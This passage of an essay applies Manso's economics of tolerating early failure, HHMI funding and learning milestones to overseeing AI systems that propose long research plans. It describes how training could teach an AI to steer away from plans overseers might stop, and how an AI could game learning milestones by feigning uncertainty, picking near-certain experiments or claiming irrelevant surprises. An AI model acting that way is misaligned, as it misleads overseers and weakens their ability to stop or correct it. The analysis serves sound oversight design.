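In Manso's model, tolerance is necessary because the person dislikes working. If they minded neither method, any share of the total reward would lead them to choose what is best for the funder. In the gold game, an AI with no such dislike that received a share of both periods' gold would explore, because 102.5 is more than 100. But training can bring the problem back by discounting late rewards. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward by 10 percent. If the second period comes one step later, the gain of 17.5 is worth 15.75, still more than the early loss of 15. If it comes two steps later, the gain is worth only 14.2, and the AI stays on Mountain 1.

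An AI also has no laboratory to close or reputation to protect, so it may lose nothing by being stopped. In the example above, stopping after a bad result would then be better for both projects, and the steady one would be worth 1.2 instead of −1.2. But if developers give every stopped plan a score of zero during training, an AI may learn to avoid plans that overseers are likely to stop. Developers can change this by giving a well-run plan some credit even when it ends early, which is easier than it is for a funder to change a scientist's career worries.

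The overseer can therefore promise not to penalise early failure without promising to let the plan continue. This distinction matters more with an AI than with a scientist, because an overseer that promised ten uninterrupted years would give up its best chance to intervene if the AI turned out to be hiding something harmful. The overseer should keep the right to stop the plan at any time on safety grounds, whatever it has agreed about scientific progress.

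Rewarding late success is harder to copy, because the outcome of a ten-year plan comes too late to train the AI that proposed it. Without that reward, tolerating early failure resembles the fixed wage in the lemonade experiment, under which people explored but searched less carefully. Developers could reward late success on tasks that last days or weeks and hope that the AI applies what it learns to longer ones, but none of these experiments on people shows whether it would.

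HHMI's approach of funding people instead of projects is also hard to apply to AI. Its judges relied on years of a scientist's independent work. An AI might build up a long record much faster, but mostly on short tasks, and its developer may replace it several times before a ten-year plan ends.

### Asking what the plan has taught

The agency could tolerate early failure and still keep the right to stop by using milestones of learning. A plan meets such a milestone by producing evidence that should raise or lower the agency's estimate of the plan's prospects, rather than by achieving a particular result, as an ordinary milestone requires.

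Suppose the origins plan has a 20 percent chance of producing a treatment worth 1,000 units, and finishing it will cost another 100. An experiment in year three will test whether a certain protein changes before symptoms appear. If it does, which has a one in three chance, the plan's chance of success rises to 50 percent. Otherwise it falls to 5 percent, and the agency should stop, because it would be spending 100 for an expected return of 50. Without the experiment, continuing is worth 200 − 100 = 100. With it, the plan is worth ⅓ × (500 − 100), or about 133.

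If the agency rewards the AI only when the protein changes, the AI will do better by proposing an experiment that is almost certain to give a positive result. If the agency gives equal credit for either answer, the AI has no reason to avoid the question or distort the result, even though one answer will end the plan. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's definition of a radical project suggests comparing such milestones by the difference between the plan's expected payoff after a good result and after a bad one. That difference is 500 − 50 = 450 here, and close to zero for padded milestones such as recruiting volunteers.

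Some organisations already do something similar. HHMI's investigators believed that reviewers at the first renewal judged them more on whether they had started uncertain new projects than on what they had achieved. Manso describes a cruder version at Bank of America, which tested new services in 25 branches and gave the team responsible a target failure rate of 30 percent. Only 10 percent of the tests failed in the first year, because the team feared that the bank would not accept too many failures. A team can also easily meet a failure target by testing bad ideas.

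An AI can also game learning milestones in subtler ways. If it already expects a result, it can pretend to have been unsure. By the standard measure of information, someone who thought both answers to a yes-or-no question equally likely learns, on average, about three and a half times as much from the result as someone who was 95 percent sure of one answer. The agency could ask independent experts to predict the result beforehand, but if only the AI understands the biology, their predictions may just reflect their ignorance. An AI could also collect credit for surprising facts that have no bearing on the plan. To prevent this, the agency should write down before each experiment what it would do differently after each possible result.

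A failed experiment can also look the same whether the AI explored seriously or worked carelessly, as explorers and idlers both usually fail at first in Manso's illustration. The agency would have to check that the experiment could have given a clear answer, which is easier than judging the whole plan but still takes expertise.

Such milestones don't help plans that produce no evidence of whether they work until the end. If the origins plan needs seven years of preparation for one decisive experiment in year eight, researchers can't honestly report much in year three about whether it will work. The agency can check that the preparation is competent, but it has to decide whether to pay for all seven years before it learns whether the central idea is right.
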